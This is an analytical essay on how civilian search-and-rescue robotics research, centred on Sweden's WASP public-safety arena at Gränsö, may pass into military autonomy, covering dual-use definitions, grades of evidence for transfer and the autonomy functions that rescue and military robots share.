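# How civilian search-and-rescue robotics programmes feed military autonomy, and the rules for dual-use research

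## What a rescue-robotics testbed is and what counts as evidence of military use

Search-and-rescue roboticists build drones, ground vehicles, boats and underwater craft to find people in danger and help rescuers reach them. Universities do much of the research, often with civilian funding and often alongside companies that also supply armed forces. Soldiers could use most of these robots' capabilities. It is hard to establish how much of the work ends up in military systems, and the rules for the people who do it depend partly on the answer.

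On 18 September 2019, WASP, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, demonstrated its rescue arena to about 100 people from universities and industry at Gränsö, a small peninsula on Sweden's east coast. The emergency was staged, and all the vehicles steered themselves. After an emergency centre received an alarm about a possible accident at sea, a delta-winged drone flew out over the archipelago, found an area of interest in the water and sent the coordinates to two quadcopters (small aircraft with four rotors) stationed nearby. The quadcopters searched the area together, detected people in the water and summoned an unmanned boat.

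The boat was a Piraya, a type built by Saab Kockums, the naval arm of the Swedish defence company Saab. In August 2021 a Piraya took part in another demonstration in the Baltic, for an EU defence research project. Saab (2021) described a scenario in which the unmanned vehicles would collect target information, build a picture of the sea area and later engage an enemy threat. The rescue work may have fed the naval work, but the use of the same type of boat in both demonstrations isn't enough to establish that.

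### Testbeds and the robots in them

A testbed is a site with shared vehicles, software and scenarios where researchers and partners try out robots under realistic conditions. The Gränsö arena is one. WASP's *WARA Public Safety* lists manned and unmanned vehicles for air, water and land, and a common software layer that lets a newcomer connect a robot to the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an 892-square-metre facility where manufacturers, first responders, soldiers and researchers can test whether a robot can cope with rubble or climb a ladder. A testbed can also be mostly software. In *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) simulated a rescue with one drone and one ground vehicle, and logged what the human operator looked at, decided and did.

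The software inside each robot forms its autonomy stack, the layers that let it sense, locate itself, plan and act. On a search drone, one layer picks a shape out of the camera image, and another works out where the drone is and hence where the shape is. A planning layer chooses the next stretch of flight, and a control layer turns that choice into motor commands. Engineers can often move one layer to a different vehicle, so a military system could contain rescue research without resembling a rescue robot. *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics*, a UT Austin news article, describes stacks for a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that would do search and rescue, firefighting, mine clearance and reconnaissance.

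A swarm is a group of robots that divide a task among themselves under one operator or none. The two quadcopters at Gränsö were about the smallest group that could be called a swarm. Maruthi Akella, an aerospace engineer at UT Austin, works on a more ambitious version for the US Department of Defense, in which air and ground vehicles split a large job into smaller ones and can join or leave during the mission.

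Engineers and funders describe how finished a technology is by its technology readiness level, or TRL, which runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (system proven in use). At levels 1 to 3, according to Finabel (2025), a European military cooperation body, research is not tied to a specific application. Prototypes mature at levels 4 to 6. The European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) similarly describes early results as often "application agnostic" and says that work at medium and high levels can have both civilian and military uses, sometimes with little adaptation. Much of the work at outdoor testbeds falls around the middle of the scale, when an algorithm moves from simulation to tests in real wind and waves. At this stage, a company can also begin to judge whether to build a product on it. Pontus de Laval, a former chief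 technology officer of Saab who sat on WASP's board, said in 2019 that companies need to know when they can start using a technology in their products, and that they can learn this from the demonstrations.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

In everyday speech and much policy writing, dual use means usable for both civilian and military purposes. The European Commission's *What are dual-use technologies?* gives artificial intelligence, advanced materials, satellites and drones as examples. This definition covers every robot at Gränsö, as well as the operator's phone.

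Export law applies the term "dual use" more narrowly than everyday speech does. The EU defines it just as broadly, but requires licences mainly for a list of several hundred items, with further controls for worrying uses and users. The phrase fits American law even less well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). People often call everything under these regulations "dual use", although some of it is purely civilian, as BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains.

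A rescue drone can therefore be called dual-use in conversation and need no export licence. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pointed out in 2026 that a research project likewise does not fall under export controls just because it won money from a "dual-use" call. It was discussing "dual-use by design", which European governments have begun to encourage. The term means research whose planners consider and enable both civilian and military uses from the outset. When the Commission published its white paper, there was no agreed definition of dual-use for funding purposes. The European Investment Bank required most of the expected revenue to come from civilian applications.

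### Who takes part, and what they want

Universities use the arena to collect data and train researchers. Linnea Persson, a doctoral student at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, was at Gränsö to collect measurements for landing a drone on a fast-moving boat, because she wanted more than simulations. She took no part in the 2019 show. Gunnar Bark, who directed the arena, said that perhaps the programme's most important goal was "to create better PhDs".

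The companies also want those people, along with early knowledge of what works. In *Research arena for collaborative autonomous rescue systems* (2019), published by the Saab-owned consultancy Combitech, the Saab manager Gunnar Holmberg said that unmanned systems working together would make up much of the company's future product range, and that such research was crucial for acquiring the expertise. In return, Saab contributed boats, engineers and a command-and-control system. Some participants work for a company and a university at the same time. Mårten Lager worked at Saab Kockums while writing a doctorate on autonomous boats at Lund University, under a Swedish arrangement that lets employees do research degrees during working hours.

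Rescue services need dependable equipment, which isn't always what roboticists most want to build. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, who develop robot tests at NIST, report that emergency responders want to "start remote and stay remote" around explosives and similar hazards, and that they struggle to see past manufacturers' marketing. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) in Texas, reports that responders preferred remote control for almost every task, because disasters always hold surprises and they wanted to watch the robot's camera feed and change the plan on the spot. Researchers had assumed that rescuers would give a robot an order and wait for it to come back. If responders still prefer remote control, less of the demand for more autonomy comes from rescuers than their presence at demonstrations would suggest.

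Civilian funders pay for scientific results and skilled people, usually with the further aim of helping national industry. WASP, funded by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, aims to give Sweden a leading position in artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and software. Some funders also restrict what the research can be for. The EU, for example, requires research in its main programme to focus exclusively on civil applications.

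Defence bodies look for talent and influence while a technology is still young. The US Army has worked with UT Austin's roboticists since 2019 and pays for a robotics centre on the campus. Garrett Warnell, an Army scientist who works inside the university's computer science department, said the arrangement lets the Army "help shape the science happening at the fundamental level". Military demand can also influence a project when no defence body takes part. WASP's account of the 2019 demonstration lists companies, universities and the Swedish Sea Rescue Society among the participants and no armed force, but one of the companies was Saab, which knows what navies buy.

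### Routes from rescue research to armed forces

Results can travel by at least six routes:

- Shared arenas: universities and defence companies test side by side, and the companies' staff take home what they learn.
- Defence-funded contests: a military agency sets a rescue-like task, pays for the best solutions and sees how every team approached it.
- Test methods: buyers specify robots by common tests for emergency and military robots, and NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* puts such purchases at over $60 million for military and civilian bomb-disposal work together.
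- Start-ups: researchers found a company on a civilian result and later sell to a defence ministry.
- Open code: anyone, armies included, can download free software that rescue projects use, such as the ArduPilot autopilot in the simulator that Prem Maben and colleagues built.
- Grants followed by defence grants: a team develops something with civilian money and then wins defence money to adapt it, which the European Commission encourages through "spin-in" calls.

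Some of these routes are much easier to trace than others. Grants have public project numbers and start-ups appear in company registers, but there is no record of what an engineer remembers from a week at a shared arena.

Technology also moves from military to rescue use, and one early case is unusually well recorded. The first reported use of robots for search and rescue came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when teams sent small machines into the rubble of the World Trade Center. Many of the robots came from the Tactical Mobile Robots programme at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. John Blitch, who had directed that programme, was also CRASAR's founding director. The robots found no survivors because none were left, but they reached places that people and dogs could not. Blitch had civilian rescue in mind even when he ran the military programme. He had been at the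 Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 and changed the subject of his master's thesis to disaster robots because of it.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims that rescue research has contributed to a military system can rest on very different kinds of evidence. Suppose a university writes a program called Tern that lets several coastguard boats divide a search area among themselves.

Documented transfer is the strongest grade of evidence and requires a record of both the civilian result and the military product or order it went into. For example, a published navy contract for mine-hunting boats that names Tern among the software the shipyard must install would prove the transfer.

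In the middle grade of evidence, the same people, company or software appear on both the civilian and military sides, but no record shows what passed between them. For example, Tern's chief programmer might take a job at that shipyard, which does not disclose what software its boats run. She would presumably use what she knows, but we could only guess whether any of Tern went with her.

The weakest evidence is similarity of function alone. For example, a navy on another continent releases a film of four boats dividing up a bay, much as Tern would direct them to, but nobody knows of any author, company or code that the two systems share.

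Real cases are rarely this clear. UT Austin's article describes Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning, an algorithm that adjusts the settings of a robot's existing navigation software to suit the terrain. It began in the laboratory of the computer scientist Peter Stone, and his group and a colleague's later moved it onto platforms for two US Army research centres. The article names both the result and its recipients, as a documented transfer would. But it's a doubtful example of a *civilian* result crossing over to military use, because the article is the university's own publicity, it mentions no vehicle in regular service, and Army scientists were already working with Stone's group.

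The Piraya belongs in the middle grade. OCEAN2020, the defence project behind the 2021 demonstration, reported that a Saab employee, Ingrid Leijonhufvud, had presented it at the 2019 rescue event in Gränsö. The firm, the boat type and at least one person connect the two. These links justify looking further, but they don't identify any algorithm or dataset that passed from one to the other.

The grades measure what is on record, which can differ from what happened. Armed forces and their suppliers keep many details secret, so a real transfer may leave only weak evidence. Universities and companies like to announce success, so even an explicit statement is worth checking for who made it and exactly what was transferred.

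Similar function is weak evidence of transfer because engineers with similar problems tend to arrive at similar solutions. If several boats have to search one bay, dividing it between them is an obvious thing to try. Rescue is also a popular test problem among people who have no rescue service as a customer. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark (2019)* recommends it as a benchmark for field robotics in general, and CRASAR's article compares roboticists who cite search and rescue to doctors who say they want to solve cancer. Sometimes there is no separate rescue technology to transfer. Defence Industry Europe's *Saab to demonstrate new naval autonomous systems capability at WEST 2025* describes one control system for unmanned vessels that Saab offers for assault, electronic warfare, reconnaissance and search and rescue. The overlap between its military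 and rescue uses may come from a general-purpose design.

An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of navies that borrowed from rescue research have boats that can divide a search area, and that 90 per cent of navies that borrowed nothing have them too. Seeing such boats multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence. A match in some unusual detail would be much stronger evidence. If the navy's software had the same misspelt variable name as Tern, or failed in the same peculiar way at the same water depth, coincidence would be a poor explanation, and the case would move up to the shared-code category.

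## Which technical functions rescue and military robots share

Rescue and military robots share most of their autonomy functions. A coastguard boat and a navy boat both have to search an area, recognise what they are looking for, determine their position, divide work with other craft, stay in contact and show an operator what is happening.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Rescue use | Military use |
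|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area search | A map, a guess at where the target is, battery limits | A route for each robot | Finding a lost hiker | Reconnaissance and patrol |
| Detection | Camera, thermal or laser data | Positions of likely people or objects, with scores | Spotting casualties | Spotting people, vehicles and equipment |
| Mapping and navigation | Camera, laser, depth or magnetic readings, often a stored map | The robot's position, sometimes a new map | Flying inside a damaged building | Moving where an enemy jams satellite signals |
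| Task allocation | A mission, and each robot's abilities and limits | Who does what, and when | Searching while delivering first aid | Dividing up reconnaissance or supply runs |
| Communication relay | Radio traffic from a robot out of range | The same traffic, passed on | Reaching robots behind rubble or hills | Extending the range of control |
| Operator interface | Positions, video and alerts | A display, and the operator's commands | Supervising a search | Supervising a patrol, approving actions |

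A function's inputs and outputs are nearly the same in rescue and military use. To adapt a rescue function for military use, engineers mostly have to change the data it relies on and the hardware it runs on. They also have to account for opponents who want the robot to fail.

### Searching an area

A search planner wants to know how likely a drone is to find someone before its battery runs out. The simplest estimate comes from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked on the hunt for submarines for the US Navy in the Second World War and later published his methods in a series of articles that includes *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956). The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, takes most of its material from Koopman, so the mathematics of search went from the military to the rescue services. The formula is

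P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

where P is the probability of finding the person, v is the drone's speed, t is the time it spends searching and A is the size of the area. W is the sweep width, the width of the strip that the drone effectively searches. A camera that finds everyone within 20 metres on either side has a sweep width of 40 metres, and so does a camera that finds half the people in an 80-metre strip.

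The formula follows from cutting the flight path into n short pieces and scattering them over the area independently of each other. Each piece sweeps an area of Wvt/n, so it has a Wvt/(nA) chance of covering the person. The chance that all the pieces miss is (1 − Wvt/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−Wvt/A) as n grows.

Suppose a drone with a sweep width of 40 metres flies at 10 metres per second for 30 minutes over 4 square kilometres. It sweeps 40 × 10 × 1,800 = 720,000 square metres, or 18% of the area. Because some of its path overlaps, its chance of finding a person there is 1 − exp(−0.18), or about 16%. Four uncoordinated drones have a chance of about 51%. If the four flew parallel strips with no gaps or overlaps, they would cover 72% of the area, which would give them a 72% chance. Reaching 90% would take 13 uncoordinated drones but only five perfectly coordinated ones.

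Coordination therefore helps a lot, but real searches get only part of the benefit. The Coast Guard's guide treats the random formula as a lower bound for organised searches and perfect sweeps as an upper bound. Errors in navigation, and survivors who drift with wind and current, bring real results closer to the lower bound. Once the typical error in the searcher's position relative to the survivor is as large as the sweep width, the guide recommends using the random formula even for an orderly search. A drone with a satellite fix can keep to 40-metre lanes over a hillside, but the lanes help much less if the survivor is drifting in the sea.

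The formula also assumes that the person is in the area A. If there is only a 70% chance of that, the four drones' 51% falls to 36%. The formula treats the person as motionless and equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and it counts all 30 minutes as searching time, with none spent flying out, returning or checking false detections. The figure for perfect sweeps also assumes that no drone loses contact or strays from its lane.

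The largest assumption is in the sweep width, which treats the camera as finding everyone in its 40-metre strip. If it finds only one in ten, the true sweep width is 4 metres, and the four drones' chance falls to about 7%, with or without coordination. Simulations can also overestimate detection. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), a study of drone searches for people who have fallen overboard, assumed detectors that find a person in an image 30%, 50% or 100% of the time, with a camera taking 30 images per second. Consecutive images look almost the same, so a detector that misses someone in one image will probably miss them in the next. If each image were treated as an independent chance, even the 30% detector would appear to find 97% of people within ten images, or a third of a second.

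Planners can do better than even coverage if they know where lost people tend to go. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame, 2026) divides a map into 30-metre squares and gives each a starting probability. These probabilities come from five models of past searches, covering factors such as how far people stray from where they were last seen and how close they stay to paths and streams. Each drone draws a random value for each nearby square, based on its current probability estimates, and flies towards the square with the highest value. The randomness makes the drones try uncertain squares as well as likely ones, and a penalty keeps them from crowding together. In simulations of three real cases from Yosemite, with 5 to 20 drones and a 30-minute battery, the method found the person in about 87% of runs over 1.5 square kilometres and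 in roughly 75 to 91% over 3.8. The simulated drones never lost contact with each other, which would be hard to achieve in a mountain park.

A reconnaissance unit could use the same planner, but it would need a different probability map because the habits of lost hikers are a poor guide to where soldiers are. Soldiers may also hide when they hear a drone, unlike lost hikers, who will probably wave at it.

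### Recognising people and objects

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained YOLO11n, a standard compact detector, to find people in aerial pictures from mountain search exercises, then tested it on locations excluded from its training. They set its threshold to give 0.5 false alarms per image, but at the new locations it gave 0.87 and found 45% of the people. When a larger model on the ground re-examined the detector's 16 best candidates in each image, the share of people found rose to about 54%.

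The casualties who most need finding may be the hardest to detect. In Venkat and Anjali's drone footage from 117 metres, a person walking on a trail was among the detector's top 16 candidates in up to 92% of images. A person in earth-coloured clothes who stayed still was among them in only 0 to 7.5% of images, depending on the clip. Venkat and Anjali also describe how the researchers Manzini and Murphy tried a detector on 18,759 images from a real search. The detector had found 84% of the people in a standard test set, but in the real images it missed members of the search team, labelled bushes and rocks as people, and gave the searchers no useful lead.

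Slower methods can do much better. Schedl and colleagues, whose work Venkat and Anjali describe, combined thermal images from many points along a flight path to see past leaves and branches. Their drone found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert, but it flew at about one metre per second and covered around six hectares in eight flights. At that rate, searching the 4 square kilometres in the example above would take more than 500 flights.

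The main thing to change for military use is the training data. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had taken publicly available AI models, retrained them on its own data from the front and put them on drones. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that such models need a constant supply of new battlefield data because the enemy keeps improving its evasion tactics. Although these models moved from public to military use, general image-recognition models may owe nothing to rescue research.

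### Navigating without satellites

GNSS-denied navigation means finding one's position without satellite signals such as GPS. Rescuers need it indoors and under rubble. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs* (Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of Bonn did this with unmodified consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI. An app on the remote control estimates each drone's movement from its video and the rough speed and heading it reports. A computer on the ground merges the drones' pictures into one three-dimensional map. In repeated flights to five target points, a drone stayed within 4.7 centimetres of its target on average. The researchers measured this distance from the drone's own estimate of its position, so the figure doesn't include any error in that estimate.

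Researchers at the Swedish arena at Gränsö worked on the same problem at sea. In their paper on the arena's architecture and experiments, Andersson and colleagues (2021) describe a method that locates a boat by comparing the depth beneath it with a chart. The software scatters thousands of guesses, called particles, around the boat's starting position and moves each one according to the boat's speed and heading. It then compares the measured depth with the charted depth at each guess, gives more weight to those that match, and draws a new set from them. Ordinary sea charts have too little detail for this to work well alone, so the researchers added a map of the Earth's magnetic field. With simulated data, the combination had a mean error of 10.2 metres. They then recorded real data on a Combat Boat 90, with GPS as the reference, and added bearings to landmarks. Combining the sources was more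 accurate than using depth or magnetism alone.

This function would need little change for military use because the researchers were already working on a military problem with a military boat, although the arena's scenario was public safety. The paper lists jamming and spoofing (false satellite signals) among its reasons for the work, and the Swedish Navy uses the boat, Saab's Combat Boat 90.

Attack drones now use similar methods. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia's Geran drones can find their way by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes them less dependent on signals that Ukraine can disrupt. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) cites a Ukrainian adviser who says Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field.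 There is no known link between the Russian work and the Swedish boat, and cruise missiles were comparing the ground beneath them with stored maps decades before either project.

Military ground robots also need to navigate without GPS. In October 2026 the Ukrainian-Estonian defence company Farsight Vision unveiled a navigation module that lets them do this (Militarnyi, *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS*, 2026). The module includes a laser sensor (Sudolsky, *Farsight Vision unveils navigation module for UGVs*, 2026). Many rescue robots also use lasers to map buildings, but this is again only a similarity of function.

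### Dividing up the work

The most distinctive software at Gränsö is a delegation framework, a way for robots and people to divide a mission among themselves. It represents the mission as a task specification tree. The leaves of the tree are elementary actions, such as flying to a point or scanning a region, and the nodes above them control when those actions happen. Four of the node types give a good idea of how it works:

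- A sequence node runs its subtasks one after another.
- A concurrent node runs its subtasks at the same time.
- A monitor node checks a condition while the mission runs and can start another subtask when the condition becomes definitely true or definitely false.
- An approval node waits for a human operator to approve some data or return new data.

Other nodes handle choices, repetition and failed actions. Each node can also have constraints, such as the earliest and latest times at which it may start.

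Andersson and colleagues give the example of a mission for a ground controller, a small DJI drone and a Yamaha RMAX unmanned helicopter. The drone has to deliver a medical kit to a given place while the helicopter scans a region, so a concurrent node starts the branches for both tasks at the same time. On the helicopter's branch, a test node checks whether the helicopter is already in the air. If it isn't, it takes off before starting the scan.

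In this example, each part of the tree already has a robot assigned to it. To make such assignments, the software starts with a call for proposals. An agent (a robot or an operator's station) that receives one checks whether it has the abilities the top node requires and can meet the constraints. If not, it refuses; otherwise, it broadcasts a request for bids on the subtasks below from agents with the right abilities. In the medical example, only agents able to carry and drop the kit would bid for the delivery. If an early choice blocks a later one, the software goes back and tries another bidder.

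The agents' commitments remain provisional until the whole tree has a workable assignment. The operator can then see the plan and accept or reject it. If the operator accepts it, the agents finalise their commitments and the mission can start.

The framework also lets a company take part without revealing how its robot works. The arena defines four levels of agent. The simplest is a sensor that only sends data, and the most advanced is a robot with the full delegation software. Saab's Piraya boat originally joined as a "direct execution agent", which accepts one task at a time and keeps its internal software hidden. A separate program, which can run on a ground station or in the cloud, translates parts of a task tree into commands for the boat. Shared demonstrations are therefore harder to use as evidence, because the Piraya could take part in a joint rescue without any university code running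 on board or any Saab code leaving the boat.

Andersson and colleagues mostly report numbers for individual components. In outdoor tests of automatic landing, a real quadcopter landed on a simulated moving boat. The controller first predicted a landing time of 10 to 12 seconds, and the landing took about 11. In another run, a gust hit the drone after nine seconds, so the controller extended its plan and continued. All the landing tests were in mild to moderate wind. The researchers tested the physical landing platform and positioning separately on the Combat Boat 90.

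Another experiment sped up the labelling of sea-mark images used to train detectors. Manual labelling took an average of 13.01 seconds per image. A semi-automatic tool went through 19,890 images and labelled 8,646 of them, taking 1.24 seconds per labelled image, which makes it about ten times faster. Averaging over all 19,890 images gives 0.56 seconds each and a speedup of about 23 times, but that comparison is less fair because it includes images that received no label. Faster labelling could matter for military transfer because it would help anyone who has to keep retraining a detector.

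More recent projects often give each robot a fixed job. In *GLIDE* (2025), one drone looks for victims while another flies 15 metres ahead of a ground robot to find terrain the robot can't cross. The researchers tested this in simulation and in the real world. Complete missions are still rare. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, notes that experiments with swarms that can't communicate mainly demonstrate navigation, formation flying and finding a lost target again, rather than a complete rescue.

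A military user could replace the medical kit with ammunition, or the search region with a stretch of coast, without changing the structure of the tree. The bidding would be harder to keep because it requires robots to exchange many radio messages, which an enemy could use to locate them. The software would also have to check that each bid came from a friendly robot.

### Staying in contact

A relay forwards radio messages from a robot that the operator can't reach directly. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* lists a continuous, two-way and usually high-bandwidth link among the requirements for a rescue robot, whatever its degree of autonomy. It recommends using other robots as relays, so that every member of a team can reach the operator as long as one can. At Gränsö, small drones can carry Wi-Fi access points into an area and set them down to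 create a temporary network.

Soldiers use relays for the same reason. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* described a type of small drone that does reconnaissance when it carries a camera and relays signals when it carries relay equipment. Military use requires more change to the radio than to the idea of relaying, because an enemy, unlike concrete or hills, can change its jamming frequency when the drones change theirs. Drones can also depend less on radio by sending less data. Venkat and Anjali's system splits the work between drone and ground, and sends 16 small crops per image, totalling 154 kilobytes, instead of full video.

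### Showing the operator what matters

The operator interface turns the robots' data into a picture a person can act on, and the person's decisions into commands. It also has to cope with delay. In the Bonn system, the resulting movement appeared on the screen an average of 0.84 seconds after the operator's command, and hardly any of this delay came from the Wi-Fi link. At that delay, steering a drone directly through a doorway would be very hard. Instead, the operator moves a virtual target in the map. The target responds at once, and the drone follows it. A safety pilot has to allow the automatic flight and can take over by moving the control sticks.

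In a small study with 16 people, Andersson and colleagues compared traditional navigation displays with three-dimensional ones for supervising an unmanned boat. Participants were significantly better at noticing and handling potentially harmful situations when they used a virtual-reality headset. This benefit is not specific to rescue, since a navy operator who supervises a patrol boat through a poor data link has much the same problem.

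A project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore shows how close rescue and military uses can get. *STARC* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a see-through-wall display for emergency response. A robot goes inside, builds a map with a laser scanner and detects people, so no sensor has to see through the wall. The responder outside carries a second laser scanner. Software matches its view to the robot's map and draws the people in red where they would appear if the wall weren't there.

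The paper illustrates two uses, a fire rescue and a hostage scene in which a police-style sniper sees the positions of terrorists and hostages. For the experiments, the researchers put the responder's scanner and display on a replica firearm. They tested the system in a laboratory, an auditorium and a tactical training centre. They measured what share of the projected points fell on the person's outline once the door was open, and the delay from the scan to the display:

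| Site | Points on the person | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Auditorium | 87.1% | 111.6 ms |
| Laboratory | 89.5% | 42.0 ms |
| Tactical centre | 82.4% | 57.7 ms |

The researchers also asked 30 people to play a modified shooting game with and without the see-through view. Nearly all the experienced gamers survived consistently with it. A police cadet benefited less, which the researchers attributed partly to limited gaming experience and partly to professional training that discourages firing through walls. The game assumed no delay. A round counted as a success when the player eliminated a computer-controlled opponent, so the test measured something closer to combat than to rescue.

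Yuan and colleagues write that the system is intended only for situational awareness in search, rescue and other safety-critical work. I know of no reason to doubt this, but the experiments make it hard to classify the project by its stated civilian purpose. The experiments are not evidence of transfer to military use either, since the paper names no military customer or product.

### What rescue trials do not supply

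Rescue teams rarely face deliberate interference. The KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes how Ukraine moved from commercial parts to military-grade communications, navigation and autonomy after 2022, because Russian electronic warfare had made the older systems inadequate. Consumer drones can be unreliable even without such interference. The Bonn researchers found that DJI's video stream sends complete frames so rarely that losing one could make the picture useless for a minute or more, and they had to re-encode the stream before passing it on. Military hardware also has to withstand shock, weather and rough handling that a demonstration in moderate wind doesn't test.

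Rescue data contain little deception, because casualties don't deliberately camouflage themselves or put out decoys. A detector can therefore score well on every rescue benchmark without having learned anything about people who are trying to fool it.

Rescue detectors only have to find people, but under the laws of war a soldier must also know whether a person is a combatant or a civilian, and whether a combatant is protected from attack because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Clothing and equipment aren't enough to establish a person's status. STARC's display would show both a hostage and a hostage-taker in red. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote in June 2025 that the machine-vision drones in Ukraine could lock onto a target but still relied on people to distinguish targets. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian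 news article, reported that AI still couldn't fully replace the operator.

Rescue trials also do not supply rules on the use of force. An approval node can make a robot wait for a human decision, but it gives the human no guidance on when force is lawful. In the STARC game, the rule against firing through walls came from the cadet's training, and the software had no equivalent.

These gaps matter more for some military jobs than for others. A boat that watches a harbour or a ground robot that carries supplies needs better radios and tougher hardware, but it does not have to choose targets, so rescue research could provide much of its software. For a weapon that selects its own targets, rescue research leaves out the hardest parts, but a defence company can develop many of them separately and add them to navigation or task-allocation software that began in a rescue project.

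## Sweden: a public-safety arena shared by universities and defence companies

Saab is involved in much of Sweden's robotics research. It supplies boats, a command system and the project leader for the arena at Gränsö, which makes the arena a sensible place to look for signs that rescue research feeds military autonomy. The best-documented case from the arena involves a small drone company in Malmö, and there is less evidence about Saab itself than one might expect.

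### WASP and its arena

The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation announced WASP in May 2015 with SEK 1.8 billion and a plan to train 200 PhD students. The programme now has SEK 6.5 billion (roughly €600 million) to spend until 2031, making it the largest research programme Sweden has ever had. WASP reports in its account of its first ten years that by April 2025 it had admitted more than 740 PhD students, of whom more than 180 had graduated, and that 80 companies and authorities had committed to it.

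Most of this work is unrelated to rescue or defence. WASP pays for mathematicians who study neural networks and for software engineers who study automatic program repair. The seven companies with the most industrial PhD students include Saab, but also Ericsson, Scania, Volvo and the drug maker AstraZeneca.

Industrial PhD students, such as Mårten Lager at Saab Kockums, are probably WASP's most direct route from research to products, because they already work for the companies that might use their research. WASP aims for at least 150 of them to graduate. A quarter of WASP's publications from 2016 to 2023 had an industrial co-author.

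The rescue arena's full name is the WASP Research Arena for Public Safety, or WARA PS. A core team helps visiting researchers connect their robots and collect data. According to WASP, the team's members come from Linköping University, KTH, Saab Kockums, Combitech, Ericsson and Sectra Communications, which makes encrypted communications equipment for governments. Saab owns both Saab Kockums and Combitech. The project leader, Jesper Tordenlid, works for Saab, and the co-project manager, Emma Jonsson, works for Combitech. Saab's staff help set up the experiments at Gränsö, so they can learn what works before the results are published.

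Academics also learn from the companies. Olov Andersson, first author of the paper on the arena's architecture, did his doctorate in WASP and was later on the team that won a DARPA contest for robots operating underground. He recommends the arenas as a chance to "talk to different people and companies about what their problems are". At Gränsö, researchers who do so will often hear about a defence company's problems.

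Saab's 2020 article *WASP* openly describes what the company gains from the programme. Saab's chief technical officer, Petter Bedoire, sat on the programme's board. Gunnar Holmberg, who coordinated Saab's part in WASP, scouted for industrial PhD students, sponsored the arena and was an adjunct professor at Linköping. The arena used Saab's command-and-control system, SAFE, and the Piraya boats. Saab presumably learned how well SAFE works with robots that others built, which is useful to a company that sells command systems.

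Holmberg expected "the old division between military systems, security systems and civilian systems" to become less significant. He reasoned that in an uncertain future people will have to combine systems that nobody designed to work together, so the systems must be adaptable and easy for humans to work with. This fairly describes what the arena studies. He also said that some of WASP's first graduates were "already back with us and contributing to the next steps in our products". A company is unlikely to state the benefit much more openly, but Holmberg named no product and Saab also has civilian customers, so the statement belongs in the middle grade of evidence.

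The arena has also become more open about defence in its announcements, although its name alone is misleading. WASP's account of the 2019 demonstration listed no armed force among the participants. By September 2024, the highlights of the annual demonstration week included "Defence innovation and dual use" (WASP, 2024), alongside search and rescue, forest protection and navigation without satellites. When WASP announced the September 2026 week, it told visitors to expect "public safety and defence scenarios", as in previous years.

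### The drone swarm challenge

In May 2026 the arena hosted a contest funded by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. The call for entries, *Drone swarm challenge 2025*, was for drone systems that could contribute to a safer society. Companies, universities, institutes and public bodies could apply for up to SEK 750,000 (about €70,000) per project for eight months' work.

Each team had to use at least two drones to watch an area and follow objects moving on the ground. One drone had to monitor the whole area and identify the objects, while another flew low, followed whichever object ranked highest on a preset list and continuously reported its exact position. New objects could appear during the test. If the list ranked vans above motorcycles, for example, the low drone would follow a motorcycle until the other drone spotted a van, then switch to finding the van and reporting its position.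 The drones were meant to do as much of this as possible without a human.

Vinnova's evaluators assessed how much an idea could contribute to new drone capabilities and a safer society, whether the applicants could carry it out and whether the plan was realistic. They also considered gender equality and climate change. None of the published criteria concerns military use. Vinnova's *Autonomous drone swarms for a safer society* (2025), the press release that announced the six winning projects, gives accidents and natural disasters as examples of situations where swarms could help. One project would detect forest fires, and another would develop "flying shepherds" to monitor grazing animals.

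All six teams came to Gränsö at the end of May for the arena's Data Collection Week, which involved 107 participants from 39 organisations and more than 30 vehicles. Combitech, a Saab subsidiary, helped host the contest with the Västervik Drone Science Park, so it could see how six teams approached the same problem. Tordenlid said that small technology companies increasingly use the arena to turn prototypes into integrated, operational systems.

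A system that could do this task would help a rescue team follow a confused person who keeps walking, or help police follow a car. But most casualties stay put once a drone has found them, and rescuers don't normally abandon one lost hiker to follow a more important one. A reconnaissance unit does have to choose between targets, because it wants to know where the most valuable vehicle is at every moment and give the coordinates to its artillery. I don't think this means Vinnova had a hidden military purpose, since its stated aims included surveillance of industrial sites, which needs much the same functions. But a team could do very well in the contest without building anything useful for mountain rescue.

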